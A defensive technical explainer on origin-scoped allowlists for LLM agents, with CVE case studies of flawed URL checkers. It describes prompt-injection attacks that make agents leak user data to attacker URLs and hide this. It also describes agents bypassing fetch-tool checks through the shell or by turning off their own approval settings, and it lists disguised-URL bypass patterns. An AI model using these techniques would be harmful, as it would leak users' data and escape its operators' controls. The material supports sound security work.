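# Origin-scoped web access for LLM agents: checking URLs against an allowlist and resisting disguised addresses

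## What an agent's web request contains and what an origin is

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects such a model to software that can act on the text, for instance by running a command or opening a web page. Developers who give an agent web access usually want to limit where it can go. They commonly use an allowlist, which is a list of approved destinations, and the software refuses requests to any other destination. In origin-scoped access, each entry on the list is an origin, which consists of a scheme, a host and a port, such as `https`, `docs.example.com` and 443. The checker is the code that decides whether a requested address matches an entry. Anyone who builds or reviews a checker has to know what the agent requests and which parts of the request determine the machine that receives it.

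### From the model's text to a connection

The model itself never accesses the network. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which documents a tool that Claude models use to read web pages, includes a sample exchange. The model writes a short block of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The block names the tool, `web_fetch`, and gives one input, the string `https://example.com/article`. Software outside the model reads that string, retrieves the page, and adds its text to the conversation, along with the URL and the time of retrieval. The model then continues writing with the page as part of its input.

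The URL (uniform resource locator, or web address) in an agent's web request begins as model output, so it may be malformed or one the user would not want the agent to open.

The tool passes the string to an HTTP client, a library that carries out the web's transfer protocol. The current HTTP standard, RFC 9110, comes from the IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet protocols as numbered RFCs. It sets out the client's steps for an `https` address:

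1. The client resolves the host to an IP address, usually through the Domain Name System (DNS).
2. It opens a connection to that IP address on the indicated port.
3. It sets up encryption with the TLS protocol and verifies that the server's certificate matches the host.
4. It sends the request.

For plain `http`, the client skips the third step. Its only evidence that it has reached the right server is then the DNS answer and an unprotected connection, which the IETF calls "a very weak sense of authority".

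### The parts of a URL

The address below is invented, and contains every part that a web URL can have:

`https://alice:secret@docs.example.com:8443/guides/setup?lang=en#install`

| Part | In the example | What the client does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Chooses the protocol, and the port if the URL has none |
| Userinfo | `alice:secret` | May use it as a login; ignores it when choosing the host |
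| Host | `docs.example.com` | Looks up its IP address and connects there |
| Port | `8443` | Connects to this port at that address |
| Path | `/guides/setup` | Sends it to the server |
| Query | `lang=en` | Sends it to the server |
| Fragment | `install` | Keeps it and sends nothing |

The scheme, host and port determine where the connection goes. If the URL has no port, the client uses the scheme's default, which is 80 for `http` and 443 for `https`. Once the connection is open, the client sends the path and query, such as `/guides/setup?lang=en`. It also repeats the host and port in the request, because one server may host many sites.

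Userinfo, host and port together form the authority. Berners-Lee (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, gives the grammar, which covers URLs because a URL is a kind of URI. The authority starts after the double slash and runs to the next slash, question mark or number sign, or to the end of the URL. Within it, an @ sign separates the userinfo from the host, and a colon separates the host from the port. A program must find these boundaries to extract the host. The rest of the URL can contain almost any text, including text that resembles an approved site. Berners-Lee notes that query strings often contain a second, complete URL as a value, and warns of userinfo crafted to look like a trusted domain name. Finding `docs.example.com` somewhere in the string therefore doesn't show that the request will go to that host.

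Userinfo has few legitimate uses left on the web. Berners-Lee deprecated the `user:password` form in 2005 because sending credentials in clear text had proved a security risk nearly everywhere it was tried. The IETF says that recipients of `http` and `https` addresses from untrusted sources should check for userinfo and treat it as an error, since it is probably there to hide the real host in a phishing attack.

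### Origins

A URL's origin is its scheme, host and port. To compute it, a program parses the URL, converts the scheme and host to lower case, and fills in the default port if the URL has none. The IETF gives the example of `https://Example.Com/happy.js`, whose origin is `https`, `example.com`, 443. Two origins are the same only if all three parts are identical.

| One URL | Another URL | Same origin? |
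|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com/start` | `https://DOCS.example.com:443/search?q=tls` | Yes: letter case in the host is irrelevant, and 443 is the default for `https` |
| `http://docs.example.com/start` | `https://docs.example.com/start` | No: the schemes differ, and so do the default ports |
| `https://docs.example.com/start` | `https://api.example.com/start` | No: the hosts differ |

Barth (2011) explains in *The Web Origin Concept* why browsers treat `http` and `https` on the same host as separate origins. An attacker who controls part of the network can alter anything that arrives over `http`. If both schemes shared an origin, an altered page could interfere with content that TLS had protected. An agent faces a simpler version of the problem, because anyone who can alter an `http` page can control what the agent reads there.

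The port matters because one host can run unrelated services, such as a public site on port 443 and something else on port 8000. The full host name matters because different people may control different names under one domain. Barth gives the example of a university, where a student's page on `example.edu` should not share an origin with the grading system on `grades.example.edu`.

At the same university, an origin can be too coarse a unit. If students publish under `https://example.edu/~student/`, with their own names in place of `student`, all their pages share one origin, whether or not the students trust each other. Barth concedes this and says the size of the unit is partly an accident of history. A developer who approves an origin for an agent therefore approves every page on it.

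Some addresses have no usable origin. A `data:` URL holds its content in its own text and names no server. Each time a program computes the URL's origin, it gets a new identifier, so the origin cannot match an allowlist entry or even an earlier result for the same URL.

### The same-origin policy

The idea of an origin comes from web browsers, which use it to keep a malicious page from interfering with others. If a user opens `attacker.com` alongside `bank.com`, the same-origin policy stops the attacker's page from reading or changing the bank's page or its stored cookies (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). Browser makers developed this rule piecemeal over many years. Barth, then at Google, wrote down its principles and an exact procedure for computing and comparing origins, which the IETF published in December 2011 as RFC 6454.

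Browsers group URLs into origins by scheme, host and port, a compromise that has lasted. Treating every URL as a separate zone would have been safer but, as Barth remarks, cumbersome, because a web application normally consists of many resources that have to work together. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, the part of the HTML standard that covers origins, calls them "the fundamental currency of the web's security model".

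An agent allowlist and the same-origin policy both work by origin, but they restrict different things. The same-origin policy mainly restricts what a page from one origin can read from another. It leaves pages largely free to send requests to other origins because, as Barth explains, a browser that blocked those requests would stop its users from following links. An allowlist restricts the sending itself. Saying that an agent runs in a browser that enforces the same-origin policy therefore doesn't answer a reviewer who asks which sites the agent may contact.

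### Two specifications, and the advice to prefer origins

Two documents define what a URL is, and current software follows one, the other, or a mixture of both. RFC 3986, written by Berners-Lee and two co-authors in 2005, is a grammar, a set of rules that a string either satisfies or breaks. The HTTP standard builds on it. WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard, continuously revises the other document, *URL*, generally known as the URL Standard. Besides a grammar, it gives a step-by-step parsing procedure, which also specifies what a program should do with many malformed inputs that browsers have always tolerated. The two documents agree on ordinary addresses but differ on some odd ones, and an attacker can exploit the differences.

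They also write default ports differently. WHATWG uses null, while RFC 6454 and the HTTP standard use 80 or 443. The origin is the same either way, but a checker has to use one convention for both origins it compares.

A developer who wants to approve something broader than an origin could approve a registrable domain, the part of a name that a customer can register, such as `example.com` in `docs.example.com`. WHATWG advises against relying on it: "Specifications should prefer the origin concept for security decisions." A program finds the registrable domain by consulting the Public Suffix List, a catalogue of the endings under which people can obtain names. The list includes both `com` and `github.io`, so `example.com` and `whatwg.github.io` are both registrable domains. Different clients have different versions of the list, so WHATWG considers the registrable domain unfit to serve as a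 hard security boundary.

Barth had given the same advice in 2011 ("NOT RECOMMENDED") and observed that the boundary reflects human custom more than anything in DNS. Many Japanese municipalities, for example, run public registries deep in the naming hierarchy.

The advice is for people who write web standards, but the reasoning applies fairly well to agents too. Suppose a developer approves the registrable domain of `whatwg.github.io`, and the checker's copy of the Public Suffix List lacks `github.io`. The checker will then compute the registrable domain as `github.io` and admit the pages of every GitHub user who publishes there. A checker that compares origins doesn't need the list.

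### Attacks that work through an agent's URL

Three kinds of attack recur in discussions of agents and the web.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an LLM treats as instructions. According to the security firm Trail of Bits, it works because language models cannot separate data from instructions, so any tool that adds outside text to the conversation, including a page fetcher, exposes the model to it.

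Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a URL is enough to do this, because the server receives the requested address and commonly logs it.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server or an agent send a request to an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. For example, an attacker might make an agent inside a company network open an administration page that the firewall blocks from outside.

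Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes a test of how an attacker can control the URL an agent requests. The testers published a short text on GitHub and had a browser agent read it. The text described everything in the agent's surroundings as trusted and instructed the agent to append the user's name to `https://attacker.com/leak/`, open the resulting link and not mention the instructions. For a user called John, the agent would request `https://attacker.com/leak/John`, and the server's owner would find the name in the log. The attacker chose the scheme, the host and all of the path except the name. Trail of Bits found the technique highly effective against the products they tested, which they did not name. According to OpenAI, an agent can also make such a request in the background, for example when it loads an embedded image, and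 the user may never notice.

Anthropic limits the danger by refusing any URL that has not already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, in a search result or on a page the tool fetched earlier. This prevents the agent from building a new address containing a stolen name. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, considers this the most protective of Anthropic's URL rules against common exfiltration attacks. But he points out that user messages may contain text from elsewhere, because applications paste documents and other content into them. A complete URL that an attacker planted in such a document therefore passes the rule.

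The browser's own defences do not reliably stop an agent from carrying data between origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. In ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode, they carried out a full attack in which a malicious page used the agent to read content from another origin and submit it through a form. Three more products, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, met the preconditions for the same attack if a prompt injection succeeded. In such products, the protection of the same-origin policy depends on the agent resisting injected instructions.

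Trail of Bits proposes extending the policy to the agent itself. The software would record the origin of every page and file that enters the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere while the record is empty, only to the recorded origin once there is one, and nowhere once there are several, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output. This rule is looser than a fixed allowlist because the first request can go to any site, but stricter because reading two approved sites would end all further requests. Both rules depend on software extracting the correct origin from a string that an attacker may have written.

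## Where to put the access check

A developer can put the access check at four points between the model's text and the connection. The model can judge the URL. The software can ask the user to decide. The fetch tool's code can compare the URL with an allowlist before it opens a connection. Or an egress proxy, a separate program through which all outgoing traffic must pass, can refuse connections to hosts that are not on its list, whichever program requests them. A firewall usually blocks traffic that bypasses the proxy.

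| Place | Information available | What is missing | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The URL, the task and everything read so far | Reliable knowledge of who wrote which text | Can judge cases that no list foresaw |
| User | Whatever the prompt displays, plus the purpose of the task | Often the technical meaning of the address; any request that triggers no prompt | Knows what the agent was supposed to do |
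| Fetch tool's code | The full URL | Requests made by other tools | Applies one rule to the whole origin every time |
| Egress proxy or firewall | Host and port, or only IP address and port | The path and query of an `https` request; the reason for it | Covers every program behind it |

For an `https` request, the client asks the proxy to open a tunnel to a host and port, then encrypts what it sends through the tunnel, so the proxy can't read the path or query unless its operator sets it up to decrypt traffic. A firewall on its own can usually check only the IP address and port, and many unrelated sites can share one IP address.

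### The model's judgement

The model has the task and the page in its context, so it could detect that a request to a payroll server is irrelevant to a question about the weather. But an attacker may have written part of that context, and the same model may accept an address on one run and refuse it on the next.

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models recognise disguised addresses. Its URLs point to known malicious sites, with misleading text added to the subdomain, path or query. Some imitate a famous site by starting with `www.google.com` and continuing into the attacker's domain. Others contain a reassuring sentence, such as `this-is-a-popular-food-delivery-service` in the path. The full collection has 61,845 URLs in ten everyday scenarios, including package tracking and job search. For each scenario, the researchers gave each of twelve models 1,575 queries,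 with a warning to look out for attacks.

The models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the URLs. On average, reassuring sentences worked 71.5% of the time and imitation worked 60.9% of the time. Kong and colleagues suggest that names like `www.google.com` appear often enough in training data for models to detect when one is in an odd place.

These rates need some discounting. Where a model accepted 10% or fewer of the URLs in a scenario, the researchers had another model rewrite the URLs to be more persuasive. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest score, 32.9%, but it accepted only about 14% before the rewriting, based on the average of its ten scenario scores. The newest of the twelve models dates from September 2025. The test also counted what the models wrote rather than what they fetched, although a browser agent did open three of the sites without trouble.

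The models also had a harder job than a checker, which only has to determine whether a site is on the list. A site's name often gives no sign that it is malicious. Kong and colleagues trained a small model to filter the URLs, which lowered acceptance by 81 percentage points on average. The filter still accepted 61% of the disguised URLs in the music scenario and 70% in the weather scenario. A correct allowlist check would have refused them all, except for any hacked legitimate sites in the collection that were on the list.

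### Instructions compared with code

Developers often write the rule into the model's instructions to strengthen its judgement. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a check in code. The agent used qwen2.5:7b, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and had secret data in its context, such as an API key, which works like a password for a web service. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The page contained planted instructions to send the secret to the attacker's server before summarising it, for example to "verify connectivity".

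The researchers planted the text in four places: the title, description, body and link text. They tested each place with and without redirects, and with the secret whole or split into four pieces, running each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (the abstract rounds the figure to 0.89). It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks the final answer looked innocent, so software that inspects only the answer would have missed them.

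They then tested defences on one combination, with the instructions in the page body and the secret sent whole. Each defence had 30 runs.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking page text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 57% | 57% |
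| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

The difference between 67% and 57% is three runs, so the tags may have added nothing. The allowlist check worked without relying on the model, which tried to send the secret in all 30 runs. But this result was nearly certain in advance, because the researchers chose a destination plainly outside the list and required an exact match, so it is not evidence that an allowlist withstands disguised addresses.

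Lan and colleagues also had no leaks with filters that search the URL for secrets, but these results are harder to interpret. With a filter for random-looking values, the agent made no attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such values because of the monitoring. This is hard to believe, since the filter acts on a URL the model has already written.

The study classes the allowlist as a network-layer defence, but the check runs when the tool executes. The experiment therefore supports enforcing the allowlist in code rather than through instructions to the model, but it doesn't show whether that code belongs in the tool or in a proxy. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports a similar result for access to tools. Models did not reliably obey an explicit list of permitted tools, while a proxy outside the model cut unauthorised calls to zero.

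The 88% applies to one small model under conditions the researchers chose to favour the attacker, with a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view. They argue that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they didn't test any.

Tests of commercial products have had mixed results. Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied seven agentic browsers and told each agent to do what a page instructed. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode obeyed the page. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused, citing rules against instructions embedded in web content. The injection was deliberately simple, and the researchers warn that a better one might succeed. Trail of Bits wrote persuasive injections and found that the models' safety training "was not a real obstacle in practice".

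Roesner and Kohlbrenner also tried to work out whether each limit came from the model or from the surrounding software. They built pages containing a frame from another origin and asked the agents for summaries. Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all read the frame. Firefox's agent could not, because the browser sent it only the outer page's text. The cause was less clear for Atlas without agent mode, which sometimes included the frame's content in early trials but didn't in the official ones. This suggests that the model could reach the text but left it out. A reviewer can rely on Firefox's limit whatever instructions a page contains, but not on the kind of limit suspected in Atlas.

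### A user's approval

The user knows the task and can recognise an unrelated request, but it is hard to get a considered answer every time. Lan and colleagues doubt that users can tell whether a request for "connectivity verification" is legitimate, and point out that asking about every request gives up much of the benefit of automation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research in which people did not reliably notice or act on browser warnings, and frequent prompts made their behaviour less secure.

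An approval prompt also can't stop requests that don't trigger it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, studied eight coding agents by intercepting their traffic and examining their code. They labelled the agents A1 to A8 because they were still reporting the flaws to vendors. A4's fetch tool didn't ask for approval, so injected text could make it send out anything in the agent's context, including the contents of files the user had open.

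A1's fetch tool always required approval. But A1 let third-party extensions set whether their own tools required approval, and a web search extension from Microsoft did not require it. Of the ten most-installed extensions that offered tools, seven skipped approval. A2 could leak data without a fetch tool. It drew diagrams from text the model wrote. A diagram could include an image from any server, and A2 contacted that server automatically.

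An agent may be able to control the mechanism that approves its actions. A1 kept its approval setting in a project file that the agent could edit without asking. Lee and colleagues wrote a web page that made the agent turn approvals off and then run a command of their choice. A3 let the model mark whether each of its own commands needed approval, and injected text caused the model to mark a command as not needing it. An allowlist has the same weakness if the agent can edit the file that holds it.

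Approval is more useful for the occasional decision to add a new entry to an allowlist than as the check on every request.

### The fetch tool's code

A check in the fetch tool has access to the whole URL, so it can compare the scheme as well as the host and port. It can also apply conditions that depend on the conversation, such as Anthropic's rule that a URL must already have appeared in the conversation. If it refuses a request, it can return the reason, so that the model looks for another source instead of retrying. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the program enforces the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt affect only what the model attempts.

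The code still has to interpret the address correctly. Mindgard's *TheLibrarian.io's AI Security Is Checked Out, and Their Disclosure Response Is Overdue* describes a late 2025 audit of The Librarian, an assistant that manages email, calendars and documents. The assistant refused to fetch `http://localhost`, which means the machine the software runs on, but accepted `2130706433`, which is the same machine's address, 127.0.0.1, written as a single number. The article attributes the refusal to "the AI" in one place and to a naive restriction on certain addresses in another, so either the model or the code may have been responsible, but either way the decision depended on how the address was written.

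The auditors used this to make the assistant try a series of internal addresses and ports and report which ones responded. They reached a service that describes the cloud server, a console for starting and stopping the company's processes, and the login page of a database tool. During the audit, the vendor replaced the fetch tool with one that rejected the numeric spelling. The new tool seems to have checked the name before looking up its IP address. Mindgard got past it with public domain names that resolve to internal addresses. CERT Coordination Center's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026), a public vulnerability notice, records that the vendor has since retired the tools and moved web retrieval to a third-party service.

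### Why a shell makes the tool's check irrelevant

Many agents also have a shell, a program that runs typed commands. If the fetch tool refuses `https://evil.example`, the agent can still run `curl https://evil.example`, which uses a common download program and bypasses any check in the fetch tool. This can happen without an attack, because a model trying to finish its task may turn to `curl` after the first attempt fails.

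Searching a command for a forbidden host doesn't reliably block requests to it, because the command can assemble the address from pieces, read it from a file, or start a second program that makes the request. To catch these cases, the checker would have to predict what arbitrary code will do.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen experiments on the command-line coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that access checks applied to individual tools, not to the agent's whole process. When the file tool blocked a write, the same write succeeded through the shell. An agent could likewise bypass a host check that exists only in the fetch tool by making the request through the shell.

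### A proxy outside the agent

To cover the shell, a check has to apply to the agent's process and to everything that process starts. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in locked-down environments, routes the agent's traffic through a proxy on the same machine, which allows 205 domains and refuses all others. A firewall rule rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent has started. Before each run, the evaluation software tries to get out through nested shells, bare IP addresses and unusual ports. If a required test fails, the software discards that environment and builds a new one.

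A proxy is also less exposed to disguised URLs. By the time an `https` request reaches it, the client has parsed the URL and sends only a host and port. The proxy checks that host and connects to it, so an attacker gains nothing from a URL that the checker and the client would parse differently. The proxy can also look up the host's IP address itself and refuse internal addresses. To guard against server-side request forgery, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking private addresses, internal names and cloud metadata services unless the agent clearly needs them.

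Controls that cover more of an agent's actions tend to capture less detail about them. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and worked out which ones a control covers from each of several positions. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers can read the content of every call passing through it, but misses connections that the agent's code opens directly. Blocking direct outgoing connections closes that path. Monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers nearly every action but records none of the content. Their test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths, so much of the comparison rests on analysis rather than testing.

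The agent's code could get around a proxy by having a helper program on the same machine make the request, though this path was not tested. A firewall rule tied to the agent's user account would not stop a helper that runs under a different account. Scheduled jobs and container services pose the same problem.

Browser agents work in the user's own browser, so a network proxy can't easily distinguish the agent's requests from the user's. For these agents, the browser is a more practical place for the check.

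### One layer or two

The access check belongs in code outside the model. A correct check in the fetch tool is enough if that tool is the agent's only route to the network. An agent that has a shell, runs code or loads third-party tools can bypass the fetch tool, so it needs an egress proxy or an equivalent restriction from the operating system.

A check in the fetch tool is still useful when an agent has a proxy. The tool can enforce the parts of a rule that the proxy can't read, such as the path, and can return the reason for a refusal to the model. Having both layers also limits the damage from a mistake in either one. For example, a proxy that admitted only listed hosts would have refused The Librarian's request for `2130706433`, even though the assistant accepted it.

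In some products, neither layer covers everything alone. Claude Code has a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the sandbox limits network access for shell commands and everything they start, but it is off by default. According to a University of Vermont guide, its file restrictions do not apply to Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which has its own permission rules. Configuring only the sandbox or only the permission rules therefore leaves some access unrestricted.

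The second layer takes work to set up and maintain. Somebody has to install the proxy, write the firewall rule, fix programs that stop working because they ignore proxy settings, and keep two allowlists consistent. If a new entry is added to only one list, one layer will allow a request that the other refuses, and a bare error code from the proxy can look like a fault at the website. The proxy's list will usually be longer, since package installers and other developer programs need hosts that the fetch tool doesn't. For an assistant that only reads a few documentation sites, a good check in the tool is probably enough. The extra work is justified for a coding agent that runs commands on a machine with credentials on it.

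Whoever sets up the outer layer should also decide what happens after a refusal. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a sandboxed command needs a host outside the allowed set, Claude Code falls back on its ordinary permission rules and asks the user about any command those rules don't already allow. This brings back the weaknesses of approval prompts if a user is present. If the agent runs unattended, it is safer to configure the command to fail.

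## How comparing URLs as text admits the wrong host

A check in the fetch tool must determine from a string which host the client will contact. The quickest check to write looks for the approved name in the string, with a function such as `startsWith`. It gives the right answer for nearly every ordinary address, so it passes casual testing. It fails when an attacker puts the approved name in a part of the address that doesn't determine the host.

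Attackers mostly exploit subdomains and userinfo. The right-hand end of a domain name determines who controls it, so the owner of `attacker.example` can create `docs.trusted.example.attacker.example` in their own DNS records without asking the owner of `trusted.example`. They can also get a valid TLS certificate for it, so the client's certificate check succeeds. Userinfo, the optional login before an @ sign, appears where a person or a simple program expects the host.

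### The faulty tests

In the examples below, a developer wants to approve `docs.trusted.example` or, when the test checks the end of the name, every host under `trusted.example`. Internet standards reserve `.example` for documentation, so nobody can register names under it, but the examples treat it like `.com`. In the Python code, `url` is the whole string and `host` is the host that a correct parser has extracted from it.

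| Faulty test | Line of code | URL that passes | Host contacted | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with | `url.startswith("https://docs.trusted.example")` | `https://docs.trusted.example.attacker.example/` | `docs.trusted.example.attacker.example` | The host name continues after the approved text |
| Starts with | The same line | `https://docs.trusted.example@attacker.example/` | `attacker.example` | The approved text is a username |
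| Ends with, no leading dot | `host.endswith("trusted.example")` | `https://untrusted.example/` | `untrusted.example` | A different domain ends in the same letters |
| Contains | `"docs.trusted.example" in url` | `https://attacker.example/?from=docs.trusted.example` | `attacker.example` | The approved text is in the query |
| Unanchored regular expression | `re.search(r"docs\.trusted\.example", url)` | `https://attacker.example/docs.trusted.example` | `attacker.example` | The approved text is in the path |
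| Unescaped regular expression | `re.fullmatch("docs.trusted.example", host)` | `https://docs-trusted.example/` | `docs-trusted.example` | A dot in the pattern matches any character, here a hyphen |
| Splitting at slashes | `url.split("/")[2].endswith(".trusted.example")` | `https://attacker.example?.trusted.example/` | `attacker.example` | The question mark has already ended the authority |
| Splitting at a colon | `urlparse(url).netloc.split(":")[0] == "docs.trusted.example"` | `https://docs.trusted.example:x@attacker.example/` | `attacker.example` | The first colon belongs to the login, not the port |

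The "starts with" test fails because the approved text can stop in the middle of the URL's authority. The text that follows can lengthen the host name, turn the approved name into a username, or add a port, so that the test admits every service on the approved host. Ending the entry with a slash, as in `https://docs.trusted.example/`, prevents all three because a slash ends the authority. But everyone who adds an entry then has to remember the slash, and the test still refuses `https://docs.trusted.example:443/`, which has the same origin. Some programs apply the test to the extracted host instead. This stops the username trick but still admits longer host names, and a slash can't help because host names don't contain slashes.

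Developers usually write an "ends with" test to admit subdomains. If the test looks for `trusted.example` without a leading dot, it also admits `untrusted.example`. The mistake is easy to overlook because `docs.trusted.example` and `api.trusted.example` pass as intended. Adding the dot excludes `untrusted.example`, but it also excludes the bare `trusted.example`, which then needs a separate comparison. The test also has to run on the host rather than the whole URL, because an attacker can put `.trusted.example` at the end of the path, query or fragment.

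A "contains" test can admit the wrong host even when nobody is attacking. Click-tracking and sharing links often include another page's full address in the query, so a link such as `https://news.example/out?to=https://docs.trusted.example/` passes a test for `docs.trusted.example` even though the request goes to `news.example`.

Regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, can reproduce any of these errors. Without anchors, which tie a pattern to the start and end of the string, a pattern amounts to a "contains" test. Python's `re.match` anchors only the start, so it amounts to a "starts with" test. Even a pattern with an anchor and escaped dots can fail. `^https://.*\.trusted\.example/` is meant to match subdomains, but `.*` also matches slashes, so `https://attacker.example/x.trusted.example/` passes. Adding a second site after a vertical bar, as in `^https://docs\.trusted\.example/|https://api\.trusted\.example/`,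 can cause another error. The anchor applies only to the part before the bar, so a search will match the second site's address anywhere in the string.

Developers who split the authority by hand usually take the text between the double slash and the next slash as the host, but a question mark or a number sign also ends the authority. Cutting at the first colon to remove a port fails when the URL includes a username and password, because a colon separates those too. It also fails on numeric IPv6 addresses, which contain colons. For example, `[2001:db8::1]` becomes `[2001`, and the checker refuses a host that may be on its list.

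### Claude Code: a longer domain

Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which retrieves web pages, could contact trusted domains such as `docs.python.org` and `modelcontextprotocol.io` without asking the user. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, Claude Code validated these domains with a `startsWith()` function, so a name like `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` would pass. Attackers would need to register only the last two parts of such a name and could create the rest themselves, although the entry refers to them registering the domain.

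According to OSV's copy of GitHub's advisory, *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), a researcher using the name 47sid-praetorian reported the flaw through the vulnerability-reporting platform HackerOne. Version 1.0.111 fixed it, and users with automatic updates had the fix before GitHub published the advisory on 3 February 2026.

Neither record includes the faulty line, so it is unclear whether the program tested the whole URL or only the host. If it tested the whole URL and the list entries included the scheme, `https://docs.python.org@attacker.example/` would have passed too.

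### Apify: hostile text from a "documentation" site

Apify runs a platform for extracting data from websites. Its MCP server makes the platform's tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. One of the tools, `fetch-apify-docs`, was meant to read only two documentation sites, which the code listed as `https://docs.apify.com` and `https://crawlee.dev`. Corgea's *Apify Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* reproduces the advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-46341, including the check:

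`ALLOWED_DOC_DOMAINS.some((domain) => url.startsWith(domain))`

This JavaScript expression is true if the URL starts with any entry on the list. Neither entry ends in a slash, so both `https://docs.apify.com.attacker.example/` and `https://docs.apify.com@attacker.example/` pass.

After the check, the tool fetched the page, converted it to plain formatted text and gave all of it to the model, preceded by "Fetched content from" and the URL. An attacker's instructions would therefore reach the model under an address beginning with `https://docs.apify.com`. A model is unlikely to treat this label as suspicious, since the models Kong and colleagues tested often accepted this kind of imitation.

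The same server had another tool, `get-html-skeleton`, with no allowlist. An agent that could use both tools could already contact any site, so the bypass gave it little extra access. The flaw matters more when a user lets the documentation tool run unattended, believing it reads only documentation, but approves other requests one at a time. Version 0.9.21 fixed the flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46341* (2026).

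### browser-use: the right parser, then the wrong cut

The third flaw is more instructive because the developers had used a URL parser. The open-source library browser-use lets a model operate a Chromium-based browser. A developer can give it a list called `allowed_domains`, and the library checks each URL against the list before opening it. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) reviewed the source code of version 0.1.44 and found a way past the list, which they describe as the project's only security mechanism.

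With `example.com` as the only approved domain, their test URL was `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`. The software handled it as follows:

1. Python's `urlparse` function correctly identified the authority, `example.com:pass@localhost:8080`. Python calls this part `netloc`.
2. The code found a colon and assumed that a port followed it. The line `domain = domain.split(':')[0]` kept only the text before the first colon, `example.com`.
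3. The code compared `example.com` with the list, found a match and approved the URL.
4. The browser parsed the original URL. It took `example.com` as the username and `pass` as the password, and connected to `localhost` on port 8080.

The faulty line works as intended on an ordinary address such as `example.com:8080`. It also blocks the simplest userinfo trick, a URL such as `https://example.com@localhost/`. The authority there has no colon, so the code compares all of `example.com@localhost` with the list and refuses it. A tester who tried only this form would have concluded that the checker handled userinfo correctly.

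For the test URL, Python's `urlparse(url).hostname` returns the right host, `localhost`, without the login or port. The developers instead took the whole authority from the parser and cut it up as text. Calling a parser is therefore not enough, because the comparison also has to use the host, scheme and port as the parser returns them. A reviewer should be suspicious of any `split`, `replace` or regular expression between the parser and the comparison.

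Other parts of the check worked better. Its suffix test included the leading dot, so `notexample.com` would have failed, and it rejected any URL that caused an error. But it ignored the scheme and port, so approving `example.com` approved every service on that host, encrypted or not. Mudryi and colleagues call the policy deny-by-default, but the function approved every URL when the list was missing or empty. A developer who emptied the list to cut off web access would have removed the restriction instead.

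Version 0.1.45 fixed the flaw, which has the number CVE-2025-47241.

### Which clients follow a URL containing userinfo

Any client will follow the longer-domain form, because `docs.trusted.example.attacker.example` is an ordinary host name. The userinfo form works only in clients that accept a login in the URL, and not all do.

Under WHATWG's Fetch Standard, which defines how scripts make web requests, `fetch()` rejects any URL string that includes credentials. The function first constructs a request object, and the constructor throws a `TypeError` before the client sends anything. A URL includes credentials if its username or password is not empty, according to the definition quoted in a comment in WebKit's test code, so a decoy domain in the username is enough to trigger the error. Firefox has applied the rule since version 43, according to bkelly's bug report, *fetch() and new Request()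 should throw TypeError on URL with username/password*.

In *Attack Techniques* (2023), a post on text/plain, the browser developer Eric Lawrence explains that Chromium accepts URLs with userinfo when it navigates to a page but blocks them when it loads the page's parts, such as images. Chrome's security team reluctantly treats the navigation behaviour as intended. Lawrence thinks browser makers should probably refuse such addresses, but nobody knows how many sites that would break, and the first browser to do so might lose users to its competitors. West (2021), a Chrome engineer, listed two exceptions to the block on page parts, one for XMLHttpRequest, an older way for scripts to make requests, and another for parts whose userinfo matches the page's.

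Firefox used to warn users about URLs with a login before an @ sign, but according to Veditz (2026), who works at Mozilla, it has since stopped. Veditz also says that browsers normally leave the login out of the first request and send it only if the server requests one. This protects the login but doesn't help an agent's user, because the first request already sends the path and query to the host after the @ sign.

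The old warning would not have stopped a leak either. In tests reported in danq.me's *Web standards sometimes disappear*, Firefox 91 sent its request before the warning appeared. Chrome 93, Edge 93 and Safari 14 also contacted the server, although Safari ignored the login. Of the command-line programs tested, `curl` sent the login immediately and `wget` sent it only when the server requested it.

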